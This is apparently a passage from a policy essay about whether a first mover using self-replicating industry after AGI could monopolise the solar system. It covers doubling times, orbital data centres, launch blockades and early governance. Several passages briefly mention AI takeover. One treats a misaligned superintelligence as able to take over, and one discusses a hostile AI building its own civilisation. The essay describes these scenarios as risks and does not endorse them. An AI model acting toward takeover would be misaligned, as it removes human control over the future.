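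A swarm could also power probes to other galaxies. The title of *Eternity in six hours* refers to the longest of four cases, in which a complete swarm needs six hours to launch fusion-powered probes to every galaxy they can reach at 80% of the speed of light. A thousandth of a swarm would take about 250 days. Both figures assume that the self-copying payload weighs 30 grams, which Armstrong and Sandberg chose partly by analogy with an acorn. For a payload of 500 tonnes, their upper limit, the complete swarm would need 11,400 years, so the question of who gets the galaxies could be settled within hours only if the payload is light.

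### Working the sum

The reader who questioned Stone's range thought it was too slow. A starting colony of 10⁹ kg, or a million tonnes, would have to grow by a factor of 10¹⁴ to reach 10²³ kg, roughly the mass of Mercury. That is about 46.5 doublings, which would take under four years at one doubling a month, or about 46 years at one a year.

| Mass of the seed | Doublings to reach 10²³ kg | One a month | One a year | One every two years |
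|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ kg (a thousand tonnes) | 56.5 | 4.7 years | 56.5 years | 113 years |
| 10⁹ kg (a million tonnes) | 46.5 | 3.9 years | 46.5 years | 93 years |
| 10¹² kg (a billion tonnes) | 36.5 | 3.0 years | 36.5 years | 73 years |

To double every month, each tonne of equipment, including the mines, refineries, chip plants and panels, would have to produce another tonne in that time. If this takes 100 megajoules per kilogram, several times what it takes to make steel from ore, the million-tonne colony would need about 38 gigawatts, which 140 square kilometres of ordinary panels could supply at Earth's distance from the Sun. At one kilogram per square metre, the panels would make up about a seventh of the colony's mass. If the average energy per kilogram were ten times higher, as it might be for an industry heavy in electronics, the panels needed would weigh more than the whole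 colony. Monthly doubling therefore requires light panels, simple products, and machines that work almost without stopping. It would also have to continue through the last few doublings, when the industry would be consuming whole worlds and would have to spread out across the solar system to cool itself.

The yearly rate requires a twelfth of the power, and each tonne of equipment has a year to produce another tonne. Growth would still have to continue for nearly half a century without a shortage.

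Scarce materials could stop either one. Stone suspects that the limit may be something needed in small amounts, such as a rare element in onboard computers or the argon that ion thrusters use. If the colony can make 99% of its mass from asteroids and has to import the other 1% from Earth, a thousand flights a year, each carrying 100 tonnes, would deliver 100,000 tonnes, enough for ten million tonnes of new industry a year. The colony would then grow by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling, and would take ten trillion years to reach 10²³ kg. The hardest assumption in estimating a doubling time is the share of its own parts the factory can make, so an estimate that omits this share is incomplete.

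In 1980 Robert Freitas worked out every stage by which a fusion-powered probe could copy itself, using what Armstrong and Sandberg describe as extraordinarily conservative assumptions. The copying machinery weighed 500 tonnes, and each generation took 500 years, mostly because the probe collected its fuel slowly. Nobody thinks this is the best anyone could do, but it shows how much D can change when a designer accounts for every step.

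### How quickly factories can copy themselves

The fullest argument for short doubling times is Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also written at Forethought. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers at every step, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology the robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, very small machines could build things at the scale of molecules and replicate in days or weeks. For this last stage they rely on experience curves, which track how costs fall as total production grows, and on the example of living things. One reader points out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and suggests breeding fast-growing biological robots to build the first conventional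 factories. But flies need air, water, warmth and food that something else has grown, and an asteroid doesn't provide these.

The yearly figure has some independent support. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other one. He supposed that robots and AI do all the work, that the economy makes its own robots and chips, and that everything it produces goes into growth. With American methods from 2017 and no new science, such an economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years when he allows for construction delays. Growth would start more slowly, because few robots exist yet and power plants take a lot of capital. Electricity generation would take about four years to double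 the first time and two years the second.

Binder's result is about Earth, because the tables describe industries with free air and water, naturally concentrated ores, and plentiful coal, gas and oil. Space has no fossil fuels, and Binder finds that giving them up moves the doubling time closer to two years than one. Other conditions could speed up growth, since panels in space get sunlight almost all the time and factories there could use designs unsuited to human workers. In the table above, a million-tonne seed needs 93 years at a two-year doubling time.

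Economists mostly object that growth depends on whichever task is hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy of many tasks in which none can fully replace another. If machines did all but one of the tasks at infinite speed, output would equal whatever people managed on the last one. They fit the model to American data and use it to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they measured which tasks had been automated in each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic.

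Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation. He replies that if one in twenty did, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could still grow twentyfold before labour ran short, by which time somebody would probably have automated the remaining task. This is a good reply for an economy on Earth, but a weaker one for a Dyson swarm. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, and a million-tonne seed needs more than forty to become a swarm. Almost all the growth would have to come after the last task had been automated, and we can't predict when that will happen from economic history or the input-output tables. Jones and Tonetti likewise find that growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last such tasks.

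An older review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and judged that most were unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. It listed physical bottlenecks among the main open questions.

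One engineering objection is that most of the technology doesn't exist. A critic of Stone's scenario noted that the groups studying how to use local materials in space and how to beam power are separate and underfunded, and compared the gap between their papers and a self-copying factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a gigafactory. The critic thought a research effort bigger than Apollo could close the gap faster. AGI might supply much of that effort, but it would still have to test the hardware, and a round trip to an asteroid takes years. These delays belong in T₀, which most published estimates of swarm construction leave out.

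### Launch costs and the first large projects

The seed has to be launched from Earth. At today's price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram to low orbit, launching a million-tonne seed would cost about $1.5 trillion and take 10,000 flights of 100 tonnes each, before anyone moved it to an asteroid. A thousand-tonne seed would cost $1.5 billion and take ten flights. Starting with the smaller seed adds ten doublings, which take ten months if industry doubles monthly and ten years if it doubles yearly. Cheaper launches therefore save little time if a small factory can copy itself. They matter much more if it can't, because somebody then has to send a large and varied factory or keep sending parts.

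The best evidence about launch costs comes from plans to put AI data centres in orbit, which would be the first reason to launch industrial equipment in very large quantities. Aviel Parrack and Fin Moorhouse examined the economics in Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (May 2026). The attraction is that a solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, orbital solar power would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth, and at about $50 it would be cheaper than every current source. Only SpaceX's Starship, a very large rocket meant to be fully reusable, is on course for such prices.

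Forethought rejects the common view that heat rules out computing in space, where a spacecraft can only get rid of it by radiation. It estimates that light carbon-fibre panels running at 40°C could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, against about 13 for those on the International Space Station, and that cooling would make up 2–5% of total cost. Engineers have demonstrated the materials in prototypes, but nobody has flown such radiators at that scale. Saxena (2026), in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*, gives a separate figure of about 13,000 square feet of panel per megawatt. That is about 830 watts per square metre, close to the upper end of Forethought's range for its own panel design, so the two sources roughly agree.

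Failed chips are a bigger cost. Technicians can replace them on Earth, but in orbit they stay broken, and the panels and radiators built for them go unused. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year, so an operator would have to buy and launch about 40% more supporting hardware over five years. That failure rate comes from a data centre on the ground, and nobody knows how much radiation would raise it. The report concludes that, without transformative AI, orbital data centres probably won't make up a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could house much or even most of the new capacity built during the 2030s.

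Company plans are far larger than that forecast suggests. Elon Musk has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, each 70 to 75 metres across (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Starcloud then asked for 88,000 and Blue Origin for 51,600, and Google has announced a project called Suncatcher. A Chinese constellation has 12 working satellites and has run one of Alibaba's language models in orbit. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced a computing platform for SpaceX's satellites (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

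Filings are weak evidence of what companies will build. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved SpaceX's Starmind constellation on 25 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (2026) reports that SpaceX must have one working satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. SpaceX did not have to post a bond, so holding the licence costs it little even if it builds nothing.

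Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects at most a pilot fleet for orbital computing. SpaceX told investors in a filing that its goal of adding 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year will take thousands of launches annually. American authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, and the rocket has reached orbit twice. The four independent cost models Canales reviewed put computing in orbit at between one and a half and more than three times the cost on the ground. He used to work at Viasat, which had petitioned the FCC to refuse SpaceX's licence, but the launch figures are easy to check. At Forethought's radiator weights, the radiators alone for 100 gigawatts would fill about 2,800 to 5,900 flights of 100 tonnes each, and panels and chips would take the total well beyond that.

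Launch supply also suffered setbacks this autumn. Saxena reports that a Vulcan rocket failed on 15 November, destroying 40 of Amazon's satellites, and that SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches from Florida had paused for at least six weeks. Starship made some progress in the same month. Exame's *SpaceX lança Starship em missão com previsão de 14 voltas* (2026) describes a test flight on 13 November that carried 26 Starlink satellites, with the ship due to return to Texas after about 14 orbits.

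Even if the orbital computing projects fully succeeded, they would fall far short of a Dyson swarm. Ten years at SpaceX's target rate would put a terawatt into orbit. A swarm capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output would have 380 billion times as much power. Reaching that would take about 38 more doublings, and launches from Earth could supply very few of them. The projects would still lower T₀ by paying for cheap rockets, large radiators, and practice in running machines that nobody can visit.

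AGI might at first delay the move into space. Forethought speculates that a country or company racing to grow might burn oil and gas on Earth for a quick boost before investing in orbit. Binder's figures are consistent with this, since his automated economy grows faster with fossil fuels than without them. In that case, an industrial explosion would first appear as a boom in mines, power plants and robot factories on the ground, and governments would have a few years' warning before the same machines started work on an asteroid.

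## Judging whether a first mover could shut others out

A few years' warning is worth much less if whoever starts first can keep the resources they take. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the economics of advanced AI, imagines a state releasing robotic machinery that doubles twelve times in a year, growing 4,096-fold. By the time a rival a year behind has the same technology, the first state's robots may already be on the Moon and all the asteroids. Shulman thinks that trying to remove them by force wouldn't really work.

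His figure depends on the length of the lead (L) and the doubling time (D). If both states start with the same amount of machinery and grow at the same rate, the leader stays ahead by a factor of 2^(L ÷ D). The table gives the size of the leader's industry as a multiple of the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every month | Every eight months | Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
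| One year | 4,096 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Four years | 280 trillion | 64 | 16 | 4 |

Shulman's scenario uses the shortest doubling time discussed here. At one doubling a year, which is roughly what Binder calculated for automated factories on Earth, a one-year lead gives a state twice as much industry as its rival. If both kept growing until they had used up the asteroids, the leader would end with two-thirds of them. At one doubling a month, the same lead would give it all but about 1/4,000 of them.

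A year is also a long lead by current standards. Avi Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that America's main advantage over China in AI is having about nine times as much computing power, and that it leads by only a few months. A lead that short gives a state a large advantage only if industry doubles every month, although more computing power could lengthen the lead once AI does most research.

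Even monthly doubling would not put many robots on each asteroid within a year. A thousand-tonne seed would grow to about four million tonnes in that time. The main belt has a million or more asteroids wider than a kilometre, so each would get about four tonnes or less. The machines would also need months or years to travel between them. Shulman's scenario needs a much larger seed or a longer lead. Otherwise the first state would have machines on many asteroids but could not use or defend most of them.

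### Earth, the Sun and the galaxy

Jordan Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats the early lead as part of a longer series of competitions. In this model, one actor could first win control of Earth's resources, probably by controlling the most powerful superintelligence or by mastering self-replicating machines. If nobody does, the competition moves to the Sun, where an actor could dominate by building a Dyson swarm. If several powers share the Sun's energy, they compete for the galaxy.

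Stone estimates that the contest for Earth will determine about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and anything later almost none. He gives the galaxy so little weight because he thinks an actor that first builds a swarm at home would have the advantage over one that sends a spacecraft straight to Alpha Centauri. The spacecraft would have to use rockets, which are slow and expensive, or lasers, which the swarm builder could interfere with as it came to dominate the solar system. The swarm builder could also use the Sun's energy to send faster probes later.

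His argument about the Sun depends on how quickly the cost of catching up rises. He supposes that a first mover, the actor that starts large-scale space industry before its rivals, launches solar collectors that power the mining of material for more collectors. After four years it has about 80 times its original collector area, and after five years about 150 times. A rival starting at either point would have to spend about 80 or 150 times as much to catch up. In an example he calls random, someone spends $500 million, and a rival who notices four years later needs $40 billion.

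Those multiples correspond to an average doubling time of about eight months, close to the pace in Armstrong and Sandberg's model. They also hold only if the late starter builds collectors no better than the originals. If the follower's industry doubled every six months and the leader's every eight, the follower would close an 80-fold gap in about 13 years, well inside the 36 years that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a full swarm. The leader could copy the improvement, but then the outcome would depend on who invents faster and how well they keep secrets. The $500 million is also optimistic, because at today's launch prices it would put about 330 tonnes into low orbit and leave nothing to pay for the machines.

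Stone also estimates that a first mover with a small head start would have about five times as much energy as its rival after about 36 years. With an eight-month doubling time, that corresponds to a head start of about 19 months. He thinks the leader could use this advantage to destroy the follower, perhaps with lasers or missiles, but admits that it's unclear how. Five times as much energy wouldn't obviously be enough to defeat a rival that has nuclear weapons and can threaten the leader's cities on Earth.

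Stone's last reason for expecting a single winner is that collectors nearer the Sun shade the ones behind them. This would start a race towards closer orbits, limited by how much heat the collectors can withstand. A flat black panel at a tenth of Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating from both sides, would reach about 1,050 kelvin, hot enough to melt aluminium. But shading weakens the case that the *first* mover would win, because a latecomer with more heat-resistant collectors could build inside the leader's swarm and take its light. Stone himself says the actor with the best design might win.

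### Raising the price of entry

*Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) is the most detailed treatment of whether a lead could last. It examines whether a first mover could gain a decisive strategic advantage, defined as an advantage big enough to dominate everyone else completely without effective opposition. Everett Dolman had already argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that control of orbit brings control of Earth, but as far as Stone and colleagues know, nobody before them had worked out what it would cost to keep others out.

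They distinguish two methods. The first, soft lock-out, means taking scarce assets that rivals can't easily replace, without using or threatening force. The main examples are filling the best orbital bands with data centres and occupying the best sites on the Moon. The sunlit ridges near the lunar south pole are especially attractive because, according to Mondaq's *The Race To Build The Space Economy*, they lie beside dark craters that probably contain ice.

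Stone and colleagues estimate that soft lock-out could add $49–73 billion to a follower's cost of building a comparable presence in space, an increase of about 5–7% on a build costing around $1 trillion. They conclude that this would help a first mover entrench its lead but would fall far short of excluding anyone.

The premium looks even smaller once growth is considered. If a follower's budget bought 7% less industry at the start, and that industry doubled every year, the follower would make up the difference in about five weeks. If it doubled every month, this would take about three days. Good Earth orbits and lunar sites are most valuable while industry depends on them, and a company mining asteroids to build solar collectors near the Sun doesn't need either for long.

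The estimate covers only the loss from being denied good locations. A first mover would also gain experience. Forethought's podcast episode on the subject lists more chances to iterate, better space robotics, and the use of material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. The rocket industry shows how such an advantage can grow. According to *A Plan B for space?*, SpaceX's Falcon 9 accounts for five of every six American launches, because developing a reliable rocket costs so much that whoever succeeds first wins the contracts that pay for the next one. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a working paper from the Bennett School of Public Policy, compares this concentration of launch capacity with the era of the East India Companies, when European states projected power overseas through private firms. The first mover could likewise be a company that its own government depends on.

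Soft lock-out is the milder method, but current law does the least to prevent it because soft lock-out requires no claim of ownership. Governments should expect some of it even if no one intends to shut rivals out.

### Blocking launches by force

Hard lock-out means using force to stop others from reaching space. Stone and colleagues focus on launch from Earth, because every newcomer has to go through it, and consider satellites that destroy rockets as they climb. Using existing launch and hardware costs, they estimate that such a system would cost a first mover $150–390 billion to set up, or $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The 20-year figures are about four times the setup figures, which is roughly the cost of rebuilding the whole system every five years. Even $1.6 trillion comes to $80 billion a year, less than a tenth of US defence spending.

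The United States is already pursuing something similar for missile defence. President Trump's Golden Dome programme would use satellites to ram ballistic missiles while their engines are still burning. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls these interceptors the programme's most contentious element. Estimates put the programme's cost at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The United States may also have the launch capacity to keep such a system supplied. According to Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026), SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying.

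In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the United States has weapons in orbit for "space control". This is evidence that Washington is willing to arm satellites, but he declined to say what kind of weapons or how many, so the announcement doesn't show whether the United States could stop launches.

Stone and colleagues write that rivals could respond by launching rockets faster than the system could destroy them, attacking the satellites, or threatening war on Earth. War on the Rocks' *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* gives similar reasons for thinking that missile defence won't work. Russia and China would add warheads, build weapons that evade the interceptors, and attack the defences directly, and a crisis would become faster and more prone to mistakes. The article cites a precedent from 2018, when Vladimir Putin announced new delivery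 systems as a direct response to America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

Whether stopping launches is easier than defending cities depends on what the rockets carry. One rocket getting through is not in itself a catastrophe, but a blockade against self-replicating industry has to stop almost everything, or its operator has to hunt down whatever gets through. A thousand-tonne seed for such an industry needs only ten flights. If a blockade destroyed nine rockets in ten, a rival could send a hundred, or start with a seed a tenth as large and grow it to full size in a little over three years at one doubling a year.

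A blockade would work better if space factories still needed parts from Earth, because a rival that landed a few machines could not keep them running. But the first mover's factories would need parts too, and rivals could threaten its launch sites. If factories could make all their own parts, the first mover would no longer depend on Earth, but a partial blockade would be useless because rivals could keep running any machines that got through.

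The system would also have to work for a long time. At one doubling a year, the million-tonne colony described in the previous section would take nine years to grow from 38 gigawatts to the roughly 19 terawatts that people produce today. For all that time the first mover would be shooting down other countries' rockets, an obvious use of force and a breach of the right of access in the Outer Space Treaty. The $150–390 billion estimate also assumes that rivals launch only from today's fixed sites, but they would have years to build others.

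Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) argue in *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* that the side that can keep replacing and launching satellites will have the advantage in a long war in orbit, whereas American planners since 2001 have worried mostly about a surprise first strike. This argument partly supports Stone and colleagues, because near-total control of launch capacity would be a great asset in such a war. It also means that a first mover couldn't win quickly and then relax.

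Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to lock others out but not use it. This seems the most likely outcome, because using it would risk nuclear war for a reward that might arrive decades later. Still, the capability could affect bargaining without being used, and the podcast episode suggests it could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens.

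### Closing space with debris

A first mover might instead try to scatter so much debris around Earth that nobody could pass. Stone and colleagues found in earlier work that this strategy is ineffective. One likely reason is that a rocket heading for the Moon or an asteroid might cross the crowded altitudes in a quarter of an hour, while a satellite stays there for years. Debris dense enough to destroy one in ten passing rockets would destroy a satellite in the same region in about two and a half hours on average, so the first mover would lose its own satellites long before it stopped its rivals.

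This makes debris a poor way to shut others out, but states can still create a lot of it. In a 2021 test, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites at an altitude of 485 kilometres, scattering more than 1,500 trackable fragments and forcing the space station's crew to shelter in their capsules for two hours. The United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Salter (2026), in *The tragedy of the orbital commons*, recalls writing five years before the Russian test that such destruction "can safely be ignored in most circumstances", because it would do too much damage to a state's reputation. Parrack's prediction could be wrong for a similar reason, since it also relies on a government deciding that force isn't worth it.

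### The 85% and the 5%

Stone and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into three cases. They assign a probability of about 10% to a baseline case, in which space is strategically important but power there mirrors power on Earth. They assign about 85% to a serious case, in which growth in space compounds into a large lead and lock-out adds a little to it, but a well-resourced follower could still recover. They assign the remaining 5% to a decisive case, in which hard lock-out gives the first mover a decisive strategic advantage.

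The baseline describes the present fairly well. Stone and colleagues note that the space industry makes up about 0.6% of the world economy, mostly communications, remote sensing and navigation. Moving away from the baseline requires an industrial explosion that extends into space, and many economists doubt this will happen this century. A reader who shares those doubts should give the baseline a probability much higher than 10%.

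The 85% figure is the probability of a big lead that comes mostly from growth, with lock-out adding only a little. Only a follower with a great deal of money and technology could close that lead, and at present that probably means the United States or China. For Brazil or Nigeria, the serious and decisive cases may be hard to tell apart, since either could leave them unable ever to take a share of off-world resources for themselves. Anyone who cares about how widely those resources are shared therefore has more reason to worry than the 5% figure alone would give them.

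The 5% is also in some tension with Stone's estimate that about 30% of the long-term future will be determined in the contest for the Sun. The two numbers measure different things, since the 5% covers domination through one method, and Stone and colleagues say other routes through space are plausible. The 30% could also cover outcomes that several powers settle together. But if Stone still accepts the 30%, he must think that most of the danger around the Sun comes from fast growth or from something else he hasn't estimated, and the cost estimates for interceptors don't apply to that.

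### Whether Earth settles the contest first

Tom Davidson raised the most important objection in a reply to Stone's post. He suspects that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without going to space. His argument depends on growth speeding up as an economy gets larger. In that case, an actor that starts with more than half of the world's resources and doesn't trade gains an ever larger share of output.

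Suppose two countries produce 60 and 40 units, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. By the time the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached only 60. When the larger reaches 480, the smaller has 96, so the larger country's share rises from 60% to 83%. Real growth rates probably wouldn't rise so steeply, and trade would let the smaller country benefit from the larger one's progress. But under exponential growth at equal rates, the shares would never change, so Davidson's conclusion depends on whether growth accelerates with size.

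The energy figures support him on timing. Energy production on Earth would have to double about 13 times to match the sunlight that reaches the planet, while a space colony starting at 38 gigawatts would have to double its production about 22 times to reach the same level. If factories doubled at the same rate in both places, rivals would have finished most of their growth on Earth before industry in space overtook industry on Earth.

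Stone accepts that his scenario resembles Davidson's and is open to the possibility that the contest for the Sun doesn't matter very much. He replies that space might offer its own advantages, such as closing off access or reaching resources first and defending them, and that growth on Earth eventually slows. He also argues that a country far behind on Earth could overtake the leader by putting its resources into a swarm first. China and the United States could end up in roughly this position, which is why the podcast episode discusses whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

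Davidson's objection seems right about the order of events. A country that already dominated Earth could take the solar system without needing to lock anyone out, and a rule about asteroids would have little effect on it. Space governance matters most if several powers can still resist one another after AGI arrives. Then none of them is likely to have a lead the others can't counter, so a blockade would be most dangerous and least likely to last.

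### Whether rivals would leave a gap

Another reader disputed that there would be a head start at all. The reader argued that if the technology to build self-replicating industry in space exists, it also exists on Earth, and everyone who has it will grow as fast as possible for fear of falling behind. A one-year delay would be decisive, so nobody would choose one. The reader compared choosing such a delay to the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century.

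Stone suggests four ways that a gap could still open. A company might already have mines and factories in space, other nations might be too busy competing for survival on Earth, one actor might invest more than anyone else would consider, or it might build slowly and secretly. The reader's objection is strong against the idea that rivals would do nothing, but weaker against Shulman's scenario, in which the rival is late because it doesn't yet have the machines. Whether a gap opens therefore depends mainly on how long one side can keep the technology to itself, and on whether a rival that has it also has enough rockets to use it.

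Secrecy is the weakest of Stone's four routes. He imagines a first mover that passes for an ordinary asteroid-mining company, whose thin collectors would be hard to see from Earth. He gives only about a 20% chance that someone could keep the project secret this way, and then not for long. The critic who thought the technology would need a research effort bigger than Apollo replied that such an effort could hardly be kept secret.

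Governments' view of space has real gaps. The Space Review reports that the region between Earth and the Moon, which governments monitor only lightly, has more than 1,000 times the volume of the space below geostationary orbit (the high orbit that many communications satellites use). The asteroid belt is far larger. But the critic's point applies before launch, when the factories, rockets and test flights are on Earth. Refineries in space also give off heat that infrared telescopes can look for. A state might find it easier to hide the purpose of an asteroid mine than the mine itself.

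### Holding what the first mover has taken

Reaching an asteroid first doesn't guarantee keeping it. The same critic doubted that one actor could stay dominant permanently, because power and data are hard to send between planets and radiation wears machines out. Radio signals take roughly 10 to 35 minutes to travel one way from Earth to the main belt, so a government on Earth couldn't direct a fight there, and its machines would have to decide for themselves when to use force.

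Defenders would also have too much to protect. A rival could ignore an occupied asteroid and mine one of the million others. Large, thin collectors would be easy to damage. Stone expects fights between spacecraft in a newly reached star system to favour the attacker, and thinks the advantage shifts to the defender only after somebody has built a swarm. If that holds in our own solar system, a first mover would be most vulnerable in its early years, when its rivals have the most reason to act. In Shulman's scenario, the leader's robots are safe mainly because they outnumber its rivals' by 4,096 to one. If the robots doubled only once a year, the leader would have just twice as many, and rivals could probably contest its claims.

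### Observations that would move the estimate

The most informative evidence would be a factory that copied itself, with a record of how long that took and how many parts it had to import. If it doubled in a month or two with almost no imports, a one-year lead would be very hard to close, and the 5% estimate would look too low. If doubling took a year or more, rivals could close most leads. Heavy dependence on imports would make rockets and launch sites the focus again.

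Launch capacity is easier to track. If Starship flies often and no other country has a comparable rocket, the American share could approach the 99% that Forethought describes, and hard lock-out would become more feasible. If a Chinese reusable rocket flew at a similar rate, lock-out would be much less feasible. The number of countries with launch sites also matters, because Stone and colleagues based their cost estimates on the sites that exist today.

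If the United States deployed Golden Dome interceptors in the numbers it has planned and refused to rule out using them against space launches, other states would have grounds to think it might shut them out. Advance notice of launches, cargo inspections or a public promise not to attack civilian rockets would be evidence against that. The gap between American and Chinese robotics would also matter. A gap of years would leave room for a head start, while a gap of a few months would support the view that nobody will wait.

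Evidence from Earth could make all of these less important. If one country's share of world output started to climb steadily after AGI, Davidson's scenario would be under way, and the contest might be over before anyone had built much in space. If several countries grew at similar rates and kept trading, they would be more likely to compete over the asteroids and the Sun.

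## Deciding what must be settled early and what can wait

Even if an early lead in space could become permanent, governments don't have to write every rule now. Some questions about space resources would be much easier to answer with help from superintelligent advisers. But a company or state may settle others by acting first, before those advisers exist.

### When a problem can be left to superintelligence

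MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a sceptic who thinks that only alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to have, needs work before superintelligence arrives. The sceptic argues that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make any space rules irrelevant, while an aligned one could write better rules than people can, so there is no point in preparing now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some kinds of work. For example, if AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, extra searching by hand today helps patients only until then.

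The sceptic also has to assume that aligned superintelligence will reach the people making a decision before that decision becomes hard to reverse. This could fail for ordinary reasons. One government might have an AI aligned with its own aims while everyone else has none. Procurement or privacy rules might stop officials from using the best systems, or officials might ignore advice they dislike. If a superintelligence worked for whoever already held the asteroids, we couldn't expect it to share them out fairly.

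*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives conditions under which waiting is a mistake, and these can serve as tests for any proposed space rule. The simplest test is whether the problem will arise before AI can help with it. In their example, a group seizes power using moderately capable AI and then controls the superintelligence that might have undone the seizure. Something similar could happen in space. Automated mines might need only good engineering, so they could be running before AI can give advice that rival governments all trust to settle disputes over them. Governments can also delay the problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement not to send settling probes beyond the solar system for now, so that superintelligence arrives first.

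The best time to solve a problem may be well before it arises. Governments may be setting precedents now that will shape what they accept later. Institutions also take years to build. The United Nations working group on space resources will have had six years by its 2027 deadline. Over six years, a thousand-tonne factory that copied itself and doubled in mass every year would become 64 times larger. If it doubled every month, it would in theory outweigh Jupiter. Superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but ministers and parliaments would still have to agree to it.

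A question should also be settled early if the parties would agree only while they don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the United States and China could agree now that whichever reached superintelligence first would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think each would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. After one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign.

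The value of such a deal depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable to a government as its share grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each government values a share of the solar system by the square root of its size, so that a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. At even odds, a gamble for everything is worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 25%, so both gain from any split that gives each of them more than that. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, it will refuse anything below 81%, which leaves the other at most 19%. At 99%, the weaker side can get at most about 2%.

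A government that valued the last asteroid as much as the first would gain nothing from such a deal, whatever the odds. The bargain therefore depends on governments mostly wanting security and prosperity, which take only a small part of the Sun's energy. This seems true of most governments, but less true of a leader who wants to fill the galaxy with followers.

America and China, the two most likely winners, also know more about their chances than they did a few years ago. But a bargain remains possible as long as America might come out ahead in space and China on Earth, because neither can then be sure of winning overall.

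### Whether early decisions would last

An early rule is worth making only if it still has effects long after its makers are gone. Many people who care about the far future doubt that it would. They argue that the effects of most actions fade as later generations overturn what earlier ones did. They make an exception for extinction, which nobody would be left to reverse, and conclude that preventing it matters far more than improving the world that survivors live in.

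MacAskill answers them in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He says an effect escapes the objection if it could easily have gone another way, lasts for a good part of civilisation's lifetime, and can be predicted to make the future better or worse. He begins with the exception for extinction. If humans died out, he thinks there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth, and about an even chance that aliens would settle our region if none did. Together, these estimates imply about a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace ours. Anyone who refuses to judge whether the replacement would be worse than us should then value preventing extinction about 75% less.

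AI takeover raises the same difficulty, since a hostile AI would probably build a civilisation of its own. This comparison is a good reply to people who work to prevent takeover but insist that nobody can predict the quality of the far future. But it doesn't show that a rule about asteroids would last.

Past rulers lost control because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, or new inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill argues that AGI could remove most of these causes. Drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, he describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would train an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it, then give that AGI authority over the police and the military, whose machines would also be loyal to the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in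 several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning James Madison's ghost to interpret the American Constitution.

Two rival countries could lock in a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police machines were built to obey it. Verifying this would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI systems than anyone has now. A treaty dividing the asteroids could then survive changes of government, and even a change of mind by both countries.

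MacAskill expects defenders to have the advantage in other star systems, so his argument there doesn't depend on AI enforcement. The first allocation of those systems would then last, whether it came from a race, an auction or a careful procedure based on a mistake. If Stone is right that attackers do better in newly reached systems, the allocation would be less secure until settlers had built up their defences.

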